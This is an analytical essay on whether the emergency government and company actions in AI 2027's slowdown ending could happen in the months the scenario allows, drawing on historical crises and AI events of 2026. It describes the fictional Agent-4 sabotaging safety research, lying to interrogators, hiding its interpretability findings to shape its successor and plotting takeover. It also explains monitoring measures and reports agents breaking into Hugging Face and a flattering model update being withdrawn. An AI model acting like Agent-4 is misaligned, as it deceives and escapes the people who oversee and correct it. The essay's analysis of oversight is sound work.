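# Could the government and company actions in AI 2027's slowdown ending happen in the months it allows?

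## What the slowdown ending depicts and how much time it gives each action

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. It follows artificial intelligence month by month from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Five people wrote it: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who turned the material into readable prose. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

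AI 2027 follows one storyline until October 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading AI company keeps going and its systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee votes to slow the company down. Over the following year, the company goes back to a weaker model that people can understand, the US President merges its rivals' computing power into the company, and the United States and China agree on a treaty and start replacing their AI chips.

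AI 2027 calls the leading American AI company OpenBrain, keeping it fictional to avoid singling out a real one. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its research, a model that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals other than the ones OpenBrain wanted. This is hard to check because Agent-4 reasons and remembers in neuralese, the scenario's term for vectors of numbers that people cannot read. The AI models of 2025 worked through problems in a chain of thought, a written text that people can read. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it shows what actually drives the answer.

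If AI advances as quickly as AI 2027 depicts, could a company, a President and two rival governments do what the slowdown ending has them do in the months it allows? Whether AI will advance that quickly is a separate question.

### From the leak to the treaty

In September 2027, OpenBrain's older model Agent-3, which is used to test the newer Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its internal workings, as would be expected if it were using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests pick up signs that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Researchers write a memo and company leaders take an interest, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so they keep Agent-4 running.

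The dates in the table come from Kokotajlo and colleagues. The last column gives each action's time allowance, which is the calendar time from its trigger to its completion. "Compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

| Month | What happens | Time allowance |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate the memo and ask for Agent-4 to stop. Leadership holds off. | None |
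| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The government and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. | Under a month from leak to vote |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shuts it down and trains a more transparent model, Safer-1. | The rest of the same month |
| November 2027 | The President merges the compute of five trailing US companies into OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute goes from 20% to 50%. | A month or less |
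| December 2027 | The United States and China consider a deal. The outcome is "Nothing". | A month, without result |
| January–May 2028 | OpenBrain builds stronger successors, up to the superintelligent Safer-4. Both countries build robot factories and weapons. | None |
| June 2028 | A US–China summit gets stuck on whether China's newest model is trustworthy. | None |
| July 2028 | Two AI systems strike a deal, and both governments accept the treaty. | About nine months from the leak |
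| August–October 2028 | Both countries replace their AI chips in step. By October the new chips are "a significant minority". | "Several months", with no end date |

The slowdown ending fits many actions into October 2027. Congress sends out subpoenas, and the White House creates the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and officials. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the scenario that the White House does this by amending OpenBrain's existing contract with the Department of Defense. The committee hears both sides and votes. Several dozen outside researchers pass vetting and question frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks until the copies contradict one another. Then OpenBrain trains Safer-1. According to the November chapter, the company "spent October training a less capable model". If that took up a good part of the month, the leak, the creation of the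 committee and the vote have to fit into its first week or two.

November has to include negotiations with the heads of the rival companies, an order under the Defense Production Act, the sale of the compute and a new leadership structure. The Act, a 1950 law, lets the President direct some private production and contracts for national defence. In December OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute to work with, so the chips have to be put into use, as well as signed for, within that one month. White House staff draw up the plan in August, which gives this action a head start.

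In the slowdown ending, AI systems negotiate the treaty after talks between the governments have failed. China sounds out US diplomats in August 2027 and gets nowhere. Talks in December fail because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technical means of checking on the other. That month produces only American measures, namely tighter export controls and an order that all chips carry hardware-enabled mechanisms (tamper-resistant devices that report or limit what a chip does). In February 2028 the President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The agreement comes in July, about nine months after the leak, and begins with a secret approach from the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, to Safer-4. The two systems settle terms between themselves and bring a treaty back to their governments, which approve it.

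In the slowdown ending, the attempts at an agreement that people lead, in August and December 2027, both fail. Even at the June summit, AI systems steer both delegations. The ending therefore contains no example of human negotiators reaching an AI agreement in nine months, and a past treaty that took nine months would not by itself show that this one could be reached as quickly.

The slowdown is also shorter than the ending's name suggests. By January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October and which AI 2027 describes as aligned. Both sides then speed up again. The whole sequence of emergency measures takes a year and continues well after OpenBrain has sped up.

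### What the authors claim for it

*AI 2027* presents the slowdown ending as a forecast of what might happen, not as a recommendation. In a box at the branching point, the authors write that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think the "slowdown" choice is better than the "race" choice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, instead wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from the laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries. The slowdown ending, by contrast, puts half the world's AI compute into one company.

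The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branching point and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. The slowdown timetable is therefore roughly what a good outcome would require, given the team's view of how fast AI progresses. It is weaker evidence of how long governments and companies usually take to do such things.

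The slowdown ending also depends on several technical successes. The authors think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4's scheming, and then there would have been no memo and no leak. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 with Agent-4's help, because unassisted humans can no longer keep up, and its staff think, but aren't certain, that they can keep Agent-4 under control during the training. The authors suspect that keeping such a model's reasoning readable will take stronger techniques than those of 2025, and they assume that someone will have developed or at least explored these by 2027. Probably the biggest assumption is that researchers can get from a misaligned model to an aligned one, Safer-2, in a couple of months, in a field that the authors' own notes describe as young and without settled methods.

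The November merger depends politically on the consent of the trailing companies' leaders, who, in return for seats in the new structure, accept token payments and do not sue. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that resistance would cause "a huge political and legal nightmare".

When they published *AI 2027*, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive. In November 2025 they added a note saying that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

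### What a month of delay costs

In the slowdown ending, a month's delay is worse than in most emergencies because AI is speeding up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would have made in a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress means better methods for turning compute into capable models. It excludes the gains from adding chips, and AI 2027 estimates that it makes up about half of all AI progress.

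The sum is a plain multiplication:

ordinary progress = multiplier × calendar time

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 70 and Safer-1 multiplies it by 20. A month with Agent-4 therefore yields 70 months of ordinary progress, or nearly six years' worth, while a month with Safer-1 yields 20. For each month OpenBrain uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4, it makes 50 fewer months of ordinary progress. At Agent-4's pace, even a one-week wait for a legal opinion corresponds to about 16 months of ordinary research.

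OpenBrain's rival, DeepCent, is two months behind in calendar time, so it would catch up in two months if OpenBrain made no progress and DeepCent kept to the same path. OpenBrain instead goes back to a weaker model and continues from there. In December, about two months after the vote, the two companies are running AIs of similar capability, OpenBrain having, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's words, "burned their lead".

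If the government hesitates in October, before the shutdown, each month of delay gives a misaligned system another 70 months' worth of research to influence, including research on its own successor. After the shutdown, in November, each month of delay instead shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. That shrinking lead drives the merger, since OpenBrain needs the extra compute to make up for having the weaker model.

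These numbers are assumptions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call their multipliers "highly uncertain estimates". Two of their qualifications make the calculation less dramatic. First, a multiplier describes relative speed, and research still runs into diminishing returns. In their illustration, if ordinary science would reach its limits after five to ten more years of work, a multiplier of 100 would bring it to those limits in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. Second, compute grows at its normal pace however good the research is, so AI progress overall speeds up by less than the multiplier. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, they estimate that overall progress is only about five times faster. By the same rule of thumb, a multiplier of 70 makes overall progress about 35 times faster, and a multiplier of 20 makes it about 10 times faster.

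Nobody has observed anything close to these values. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes coding at the leading companies about twice as fast. The update also cites a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times that METR itself thought too low, and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, which averaged 4 times. These figures are all for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains that research as a whole speeds up less because experiments have to wait for compute. The worked example shows why people in the scenario hurry, but it cannot show that real officials would lose as much from a month's delay.

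### Timing an emergency action

No government has merged five companies' computing power, so we can't use history to estimate how long the whole action would take. Estimating is easier if we split the action into five stages.

- **Notice:** someone with the power to act learns that there is a problem.
- **Decision:** they choose what to do about it.
- **Authorisation:** they obtain the legal power, contract or consent that they need.
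- **Execution:** people carry the decision out.
- **Verification:** someone checks that it really happened and that it worked.

In the November merger, the notice is OpenBrain's shrinking lead, and the President makes the decision. Authorisation comes from the Defense Production Act and the consent of the companies' leaders. Execution means moving the work onto the new machines and bringing the data centres up to the required security. Verification would mean checking that the security holds and that the trailing companies have stopped their own projects. AI 2027 narrates the bargaining and the legal order, but it treats execution mostly as a change in a percentage and describes no check that the trailing projects have stopped. Past cases of moving equipment or inspecting sites are most useful for understanding execution and verification.

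The stages can take less time than their sum because some of them can overlap. Lawyers can draft an order while the President is still deciding, as White House staff do in the scenario when they plan the merger in August. Engineers can prepare a site before the sale is final if its owner agrees. Verification can run alongside execution, as in AI 2027's chip replacement, where each side upgrades a portion at a time so that neither gains by backing out. If authorisation takes six weeks and technical preparation takes four, doing both at once takes six weeks instead of ten.

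Other parts of the order are fixed. People must notice a problem before they can decide what to do about it. A government needs authority before it can lawfully take an unwilling company's machines. The final check must come after the work is done, and the checking methods must exist before anyone can use them. The shortest possible duration is therefore the length of the longest chain of stages in which each must wait for the one before it.

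Historical cases need a common starting point, and the first warning is the fairest one. The choice of starting point changes even the scenario's own durations. The vote to slow down takes perhaps two weeks from the leak, but about a month from the September memo. The treaty takes nine months from the leak and eleven from China's first overtures. Timing a real emergency from the day the President signed an order would leave out the slow period between the first warning and the order, and would make the scenario's schedule look quite ordinary.

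The choice of cases can mislead in the same direction. People remember the emergencies in which governments moved fast. Those cases show that such speed is possible, but estimating how likely it is also requires counting the cases that dragged on or collapsed. The stage each case reached matters too. A government that announced a measure within a week and took two years to carry it out is evidence of a quick decision and slow execution.

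### If AI progress is faster or slower

The time allowances hold only at the scenario's pace of AI progress. During 2027, its AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* calls this pace roughly a median guess and says the change could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. If DeepCent's pursuit and the growth of Agent-4's abilities speed up or slow down together, the time available for each action shrinks or grows accordingly.

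So far, AI progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario by comparing real figures, such as revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, with the predicted ones. In February 2026 it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of in 2027. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The table divides the time the scenario allows for each action by these rates.

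| Period in the scenario | As written | Five times faster | At 90% of the pace | At 70% of the pace | Five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, vote, shutdown and Safer-1 | 1 month | 6 days | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 5 months |
| Merging the compute | 1 month | 6 days | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 5 months |
| DeepCent's distance behind | 2 months | 12 days | 2.2 months | 2.9 months | 10 months |
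| Leak to treaty | 9 months | 8 weeks | 10 months | 13 months | 3¾ years |
| Treaty to a significant minority of new chips | 3 months | 18 days | 3.3 months | 4.3 months | 15 months |

The August range only extends a month to five or six weeks, which is still too short for an action that needs half a year. A factor of five in either direction matters much more. Five months would give a merger time for a contested legal order and perhaps a first round in court, while six days would hardly be enough to arrange a meeting of the company heads.

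Proportional scaling is a simplification, because slower AI research delays the deadline much more than it slows the work. Courts, legislatures and construction crews do not slow down with AI research, so the schedule becomes easier to meet. The chip replacement is a partial exception, since in the scenario AI systems design the new chips and direct the factories, and slower AI would slow that work too. The gradings are also a weak guide to the pace at the moment of the vote, because they cover 2025 and part of 2026, before the authors expect AI research to feed on itself. The AI Futures Project lists a further update, dated 10 November 2026, whose title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests that the authors now lean back towards the shorter allowances.

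The gap between rivals matters as much as the overall pace, and the evidence on it is mixed. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the best Chinese models about four months behind the American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and said the true gap was probably wider. A four-month lead would give OpenBrain twice as much time as it has in the scenario. But *AI 2027* put the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project found the top American companies only zero to two months apart. With a gap that small, a company that slowed down alone in October could lose its lead to an American competitor before the November merger took effect, so the government would have to restrain the other companies at about the same time as the vote.

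## How a warning becomes a decision to slow down

Every later action in the slowdown ending depends on the Oversight Committee's vote, which has to come within about two weeks of the leak. Governments have made emergency decisions that quickly, but mostly when everyone could already see the harm. The US government's response to AI incidents in 2026 was much slower.

### From the memo to the vote

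The safety researchers' memo achieves little until the *New York Times* publishes it. Besides misalignment, the newspaper's story describes tests in which Agent-4 shows an alarming ability to help with biological weapons and to do most office jobs. The public already disliked OpenBrain in July, when 25% approved of the company and 60% disapproved, and 20% of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders call for a pause. In AI 2027, the White House has several motives for tightening its control. It fears a misaligned model and a private company with too much power, and it has ordinary worries such as job losses. Officials can therefore demand a say in the company without first accepting the technical case against Agent-4.

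The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO but drops the idea after employees protest. It then sets up the committee, which hears from both sides. The worried researchers want all internal use of Agent-4 to stop. Their opponents point again to the thin evidence and the short lead over DeepCent. The CEO proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring that would let the company continue at almost full speed.

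The vote could easily go the other way. In the race ending, the same committee hears the same arguments and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so two switched votes would change the ending. AI 2027 does not say how the ten seats divide, only that "several" government employees sit alongside the company's leadership. If officials held four seats and all voted to slow down, they would still need two company leaders to vote for giving up their own lead.

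OpenBrain's relationship with the government gives the process a head start. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, from January 2027 about 50 officials know what the company's best models can do, so the White House has informed people to appoint. In August a small group starts planning for an AI that "goes rogue", and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. But the planners mostly worry about a model escaping and allying with a foreign power, and nobody is sure how to plan for that. They have not prepared for a model that stays where it is and quietly sabotages research.

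A public warning from insiders does not by itself produce a decision to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on 29 July that these workers were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. Two months later, the government and the leading companies agreed on voluntary safeguards, not a slowdown. But the OpenBrain memo is harder for officials to put aside than this general appeal, because it contains specific accusations against a particular model.

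Tabletop exercises add a little evidence on how people in these roles behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 rounds of a game in which players act for governments and AI companies. One recurring theme was that unexpected crises can sharply change the course of AI development, which fits the leak in AI 2027. The game provides little evidence about timing, because players can carry out a decision without waiting for a lawyer or a contracting officer.

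### What a contract can and cannot do

The White House creates the committee by amending a contract from late 2026, when the Department of Defense starts paying OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research under an Other Transaction agreement. An Other Transaction is a binding agreement between a federal agency and, usually, a company, and most government purchasing rules don't apply to it. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose it to be specific and are "not at all confident" that the government would use it.

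That guess seems reasonable. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gained the power to make other transaction agreements in 1989, and MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes a current policy of preferring them where they suit the work. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide* (2023) puts defence spending through these agreements at more than $37 billion from 2019 through 2021. In June 2025 the Department of Defense gave OpenAI one of these agreements, worth up to $200 million.

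A joint committee would not be out of place in such an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the parties can structure these deals as joint ventures or partnerships, and partners in a joint venture often manage it together.

It is less clear how far the committee's power could reach. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires a prototype project to be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or to improving its equipment and systems. That covers new military uses of commercial technology, so much of the work with Agent-4 would qualify. But the Oversight Committee votes on all of OpenBrain's internal use of the model, including research towards the company's next one. OpenBrain could promise to obey the committee on work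 that doesn't qualify, but the government might struggle to enforce that promise if the company later changed its mind. The government's simplest remedy would be to stop paying, which would leave Agent-4 running.

OpenBrain would almost certainly have to agree to the amendment. In ordinary federal contracts, under the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 43 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), a contracting officer can act alone to make administrative changes, issue change orders or use a power already in the contract, but other changes need both signatures. Other Transactions have their own terms, and a company is unlikely to have signed one that let the government put a committee over its research without its consent. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reasons to sign, since the public is angry, Congress has sent subpoenas, and the company depends on the White House for help with security and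 protection from regulation.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts a company's defence business. The designation gave officials no vote over Anthropic's research. They also found its models hard to give up. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the designation. A threat to end the contract would be even less believable in the scenario, where the government thinks it needs OpenBrain to stay ahead of China.

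The amendment could take an extra month if it raises the department's cost above $500 million. For a prototype project above that threshold, a senior official must find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and the department must give the congressional defence committees at least 30 days' written notice. If the department sent the notice on 1 October, the 30 days would end on 31 October.

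The White House could probably avoid the wait by adding the committee without adding money. It could also use a follow-on production contract, which the department may award after a successful prototype. The department would then have to notify Congress only when it uses the authority, not 30 days earlier. So the law seems to allow a very quick amendment if OpenBrain cooperates.

### Why Congress and the courts might stay out

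In the scenario's account of early 2027, OpenBrain worries only about the White House because, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's view, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop the company. By October the leak has supplied at least some of the missing information, and Congress is demanding documents and testimony.

Congress and the courts can act quickly, so slowness is not a strong reason to expect them to stay out. Congress has passed very large emergency laws within three weeks of a crisis, as the cases below show, and courts can be quicker still. On 27 January 2017 President Trump signed an order restricting travel from seven countries. A federal judge in New York blocked deportations under it the next day, and a judge in Seattle suspended its main provisions nationwide on 3 February. In both cases, the plaintiffs had an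 obvious injury. Few people could show such an injury from the amendment in the scenario, because the company it affects most has agreed to it.

Courts sometimes let a disputed measure stand while they consider it. Transformer reported that judges on the federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request to temporarily limit its supply-chain designation, but kept the case for a full decision. A court might likewise let the Oversight Committee vote while a legal challenge to it is pending.

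AI 2027 is probably right that Congress would not decide to slow down in October, and division seems the best of the reasons it gives. Disagreement would probably be a bigger obstacle than procedure. Many of the scenario's legislators say stopping AI is their top priority, yet Congress passes only a few payments for displaced workers. Both parties have voted for emergency payments before, but a law ordering America's leading AI company to give up most of its lead over China would be much harder to agree on.

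### How long other emergency decisions took

The table shows how long five US decisions took, counted both from an early warning that informed people could have acted on and from the day the crisis became plain to nearly everyone. Choosing these dates takes some judgement, particularly for the two banking crises, but moving them by a few weeks would not change the pattern.

| Decision | Early warning | Plain crisis | Decisive act | From warning | From crisis |
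|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | 11 December 1930: a large New York bank, the Bank of United States, fails | 14 February 1933: Michigan closes its banks | 9 March 1933 | 27 months | 23 days |
| Bank rescue of 2008 | 9 August 2007: BNP Paribas freezes three funds | 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers goes bankrupt | 3 October 2008 | Nearly 14 months | 18 days |
| COVID-19 national emergency | 31 December 2019: the World Health Organization learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 11 March 2020: it declares a pandemic | 13 March 2020 | 73 days | 2 days |
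| CARES Act | 31 December 2019 | 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 87 days | 16 days |
| Atomic bomb programme | 2 August 1939: date of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt | None | 9 October 1941: Roosevelt approves a major effort | 26 months | Not applicable |

Early on 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, Roosevelt ordered every bank in the country to close. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave him doubtful authority in peacetime. Three days later Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which approved the closure, and he signed it that evening. Officials from the outgoing administration and the Federal Reserve had helped prepare both texts. President Hoover had considered a similar proclamation but would not issue one without Roosevelt's support, so the national closure waited until Roosevelt took office.

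The bank holiday is the closest of these cases to the committee's vote, because the government stopped a whole industry and then checked the banks. Those that officials judged sound began to reopen on 13 March. But every bank had to close at the same time, and many states had already closed or restricted theirs, so a bank that obeyed the order did not lose business to a rival. OpenBrain, by contrast, would slow down while DeepCent kept going.

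In 2008 the Treasury also had a head start. In April its staff had outlined a plan for rescuing the banks, and on 20 September, five days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Treasury sent Congress a proposal about three pages long. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell about 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House accepted it two days later by 263 to 171. The failed vote delayed the bill by only four days, because members could see from the markets almost immediately what damage they might have caused.

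The CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, was introduced in the Senate on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed it 96–0, and the President signed it on 27 March. Legislators had less bill text ready than in the banking crises, but they could build on existing unemployment insurance and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending powers.

In all these fast cases, people could see the harm, and a legal power or programme already existed to build on. A draft written in advance also saved time in the banking crises. The 2008 and 2020 laws mainly handed out money, which makes it easier to win over the people affected.

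OpenBrain's case has some of these advantages, since the contract exists and well-informed officials are already in place. But Agent-4 has not caused visible harm, such as a market crash or a surge in hospital patients, and the evidence against it consists of odd test results that experts interpret differently. If the committee votes to continue, there may be no immediate event to change anyone's mind, as the fall in share prices did in 2008. To the committee, DeepCent's progress would probably look like the more concrete danger.

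The atomic bomb programme began with a warning of this more abstract kind. The physicist Leo Szilard helped to write a letter to Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein and dated 2 August 1939, which said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The economist Alexander Sachs did not present it to Roosevelt until 11 October. Within days the government formed a committee on uranium, which met on 21 October and approved $6,000 for experiments. The government did not commit seriously until October 1941, two years after Roosevelt received the warning, and did so only after British scientists had independently concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, in August 1942, three years after the letter was written.

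In the slowdown ending, outside researchers examine Agent-4 only after the vote. A more cautious committee might want their findings first. That would put several weeks of technical work before the decision to slow down.

The early response to COVID-19 shows that a government can receive a warning promptly and still hesitate. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, a month after the first reports from Wuhan, and the President declared a national emergency six weeks after that. The virus was spreading exponentially, so each week of waiting made the problem larger, as waiting does with Agent-4. Once the danger was plain, declaring the national emergency took two days and passing the relief law took about two weeks.

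### Washington's response to AI incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the public learned of it within days without a whistleblower. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The most prominent joint response by the government and the companies came on 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent board members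 in charge of the process. The controls should, among other things, keep models from hacking into systems unintentionally.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the accord has no legal force. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord's text leaves room for turning the commitments into law "over time". Some companies had paused part of their own work, but the accord did not require anyone to slow down. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, the same size as the scenario's committee on the day of its vote, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

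On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology official. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* noted that Trump had first promised an AI task force a month earlier. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, 200 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the government would still have to adopt its recommendations.

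The scenario allows less than a month for the government to gain binding authority over a company's research and exercise it. In 2026, the result after two and a half months was promises that nobody can enforce, partly because that was what the administration wanted. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the administration's earlier executive actions that summer as voluntary, focused on security and favourable to AI adoption. At the signing Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and Clayton has warned about the risk of not being first. In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives make much the same argument against slowing down.

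The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario, because its officials would have more reason to hurry. Agent-4 is far more capable than the agents of July 2026, and it is suspected of wanting to control its own successor. By October 2027, officials would also have watched AI research speed up dramatically for most of a year. Still, the 2026 response is the best available evidence of how this administration handles AI incidents, and it suggests that a public scandal is not enough to make the administration restrain a leading company.

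Slow reporting could also use up the available time before any decision begins. In the incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay is longer than DeepCent's entire lag behind OpenBrain in the scenario. Notice can be much quicker when the victim detects the problem and chooses to publish it, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed an attack on its own systems within about five days.

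The US government has been working on its reporting channels. Faegre Drinker (2026) described Gold Eagle, a federal scheme for receiving and coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and noted that its legal basis was unclear. It could help with flaws that AI systems find or exploit, but it isn't designed for suspicions about a model's goals. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the new task force will also look at how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. For now, a memo like OpenBrain's might still have to be leaked to reach anyone able to act on it.

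### A realistic time for the October steps

If there is a leak, the company cooperates and officials already know the models, the vote could plausibly come two to three weeks after publication. Lawyers might need a week to draft the amendment and settle it with OpenBrain, and appointing members, hearing both sides and voting might take about another week. The fast historical cases make this timeline believable, but it leaves little or no time to spare in the scenario's October. One round of serious bargaining over who holds the deciding votes would push the decision into November.

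Two to four months seems more likely. The COVID-19 national emergency came 73 days after the first warning. The White House accord came 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and it gave officials no power over research. A binding accord would be harder to negotiate, and a committee that first asked outside experts to test the evidence would need even longer. Visible harm could speed up the decision, for instance if Agent-4 caused damage that its makers could not explain away. In the scenario, Agent-4 has good reason to avoid causing such damage, because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it as long as it appears aligned.

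## Returning to a model whose reasoning people can read

Once the Oversight Committee has voted to slow down, OpenBrain has two or three weeks of October left to restrain Agent-4, show that it has been lying, shut it down and train a replacement. AI companies halted or withdrew models within days in 2025 and 2026, so the first part of this schedule is believable. The replacement is much harder to believe, because no company has announced that it rebuilt a leading model to make its reasoning easier to read, and the reasoning of OpenAI's best models became harder to read during 2026.

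### The steps from Agent-4 to Safer-1

After the vote, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory bank that half a million copies had been using to pass thoughts directly to each other. The copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, a workplace chat service, where weaker models can read everything. Many copies have to invent new lies to keep up the old ones, and the alignment team uses these lies to train a lie detector.

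OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, its restricted project has only about ten people with at least a year's experience aligning superhuman systems, so the newcomers multiply its expertise by five. They review Agent-4's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When they question the frozen copies in isolation, every copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans, and contradictions appear only when the researchers press for details. Agent-4 has in fact mostly solved interpretability, but it hid the results so that it could use them to make the next model serve Agent-4's goals.

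This persuades the leadership to shut down Agent-4 and restart older models such as Agent-3. The enlarged team explores dozens of ideas and puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought, which leads to Safer-1.

OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant or researcher. Agent-2 dates from January 2027, before OpenBrain introduced neuralese with Agent-3, so a model built on it can think in words. The team avoids rewarding Safer-1 for thoughts that look nice, since that would teach it to hide the others, and adds paraphrasers, programs that reword the reasoning so the model cannot easily hide a code in its word choice. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it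 out.

Safer-1 is still misaligned because most of its training environment is the same as before. OpenBrain relies on being able to spot any plot in Safer-1's reasoning before it gets far. Switching to this model lowers OpenBrain's research multiplier from 70 to 20.

The order of events is a little unclear. In the main story, Kokotajlo and colleagues put Agent-4's shutdown before the search for a new design, but their notes have Agent-4 helping to train Safer-1. Both can be true if the training starts during the interrogations, or if OpenBrain keeps a few copies of Agent-4 running under guard. An overlap would save time, but it would mean that a model suspected of corrupting its successor helps train Safer-1.

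Building Safer-1 also takes much more work than restoring an old model. When Agent-2 was new, it only tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. For Safer-1 to reach 20 times, OpenBrain has to make most of what it learned from January to September work in a model without neuralese. Restarting Agent-3 would be far quicker and give about the same research speed, since OpenBrain had reached 25 times with it by August. But people can't read Agent-3's reasoning either, and it too is misaligned, though it isn't plotting against the company.

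### Stopping and withdrawing models in practice

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, the update reached all users on 25 April, and by 27 April staff had seen enough problems to act. OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It didn't have to rebuild anything, because that version had been out of use for only a few days.

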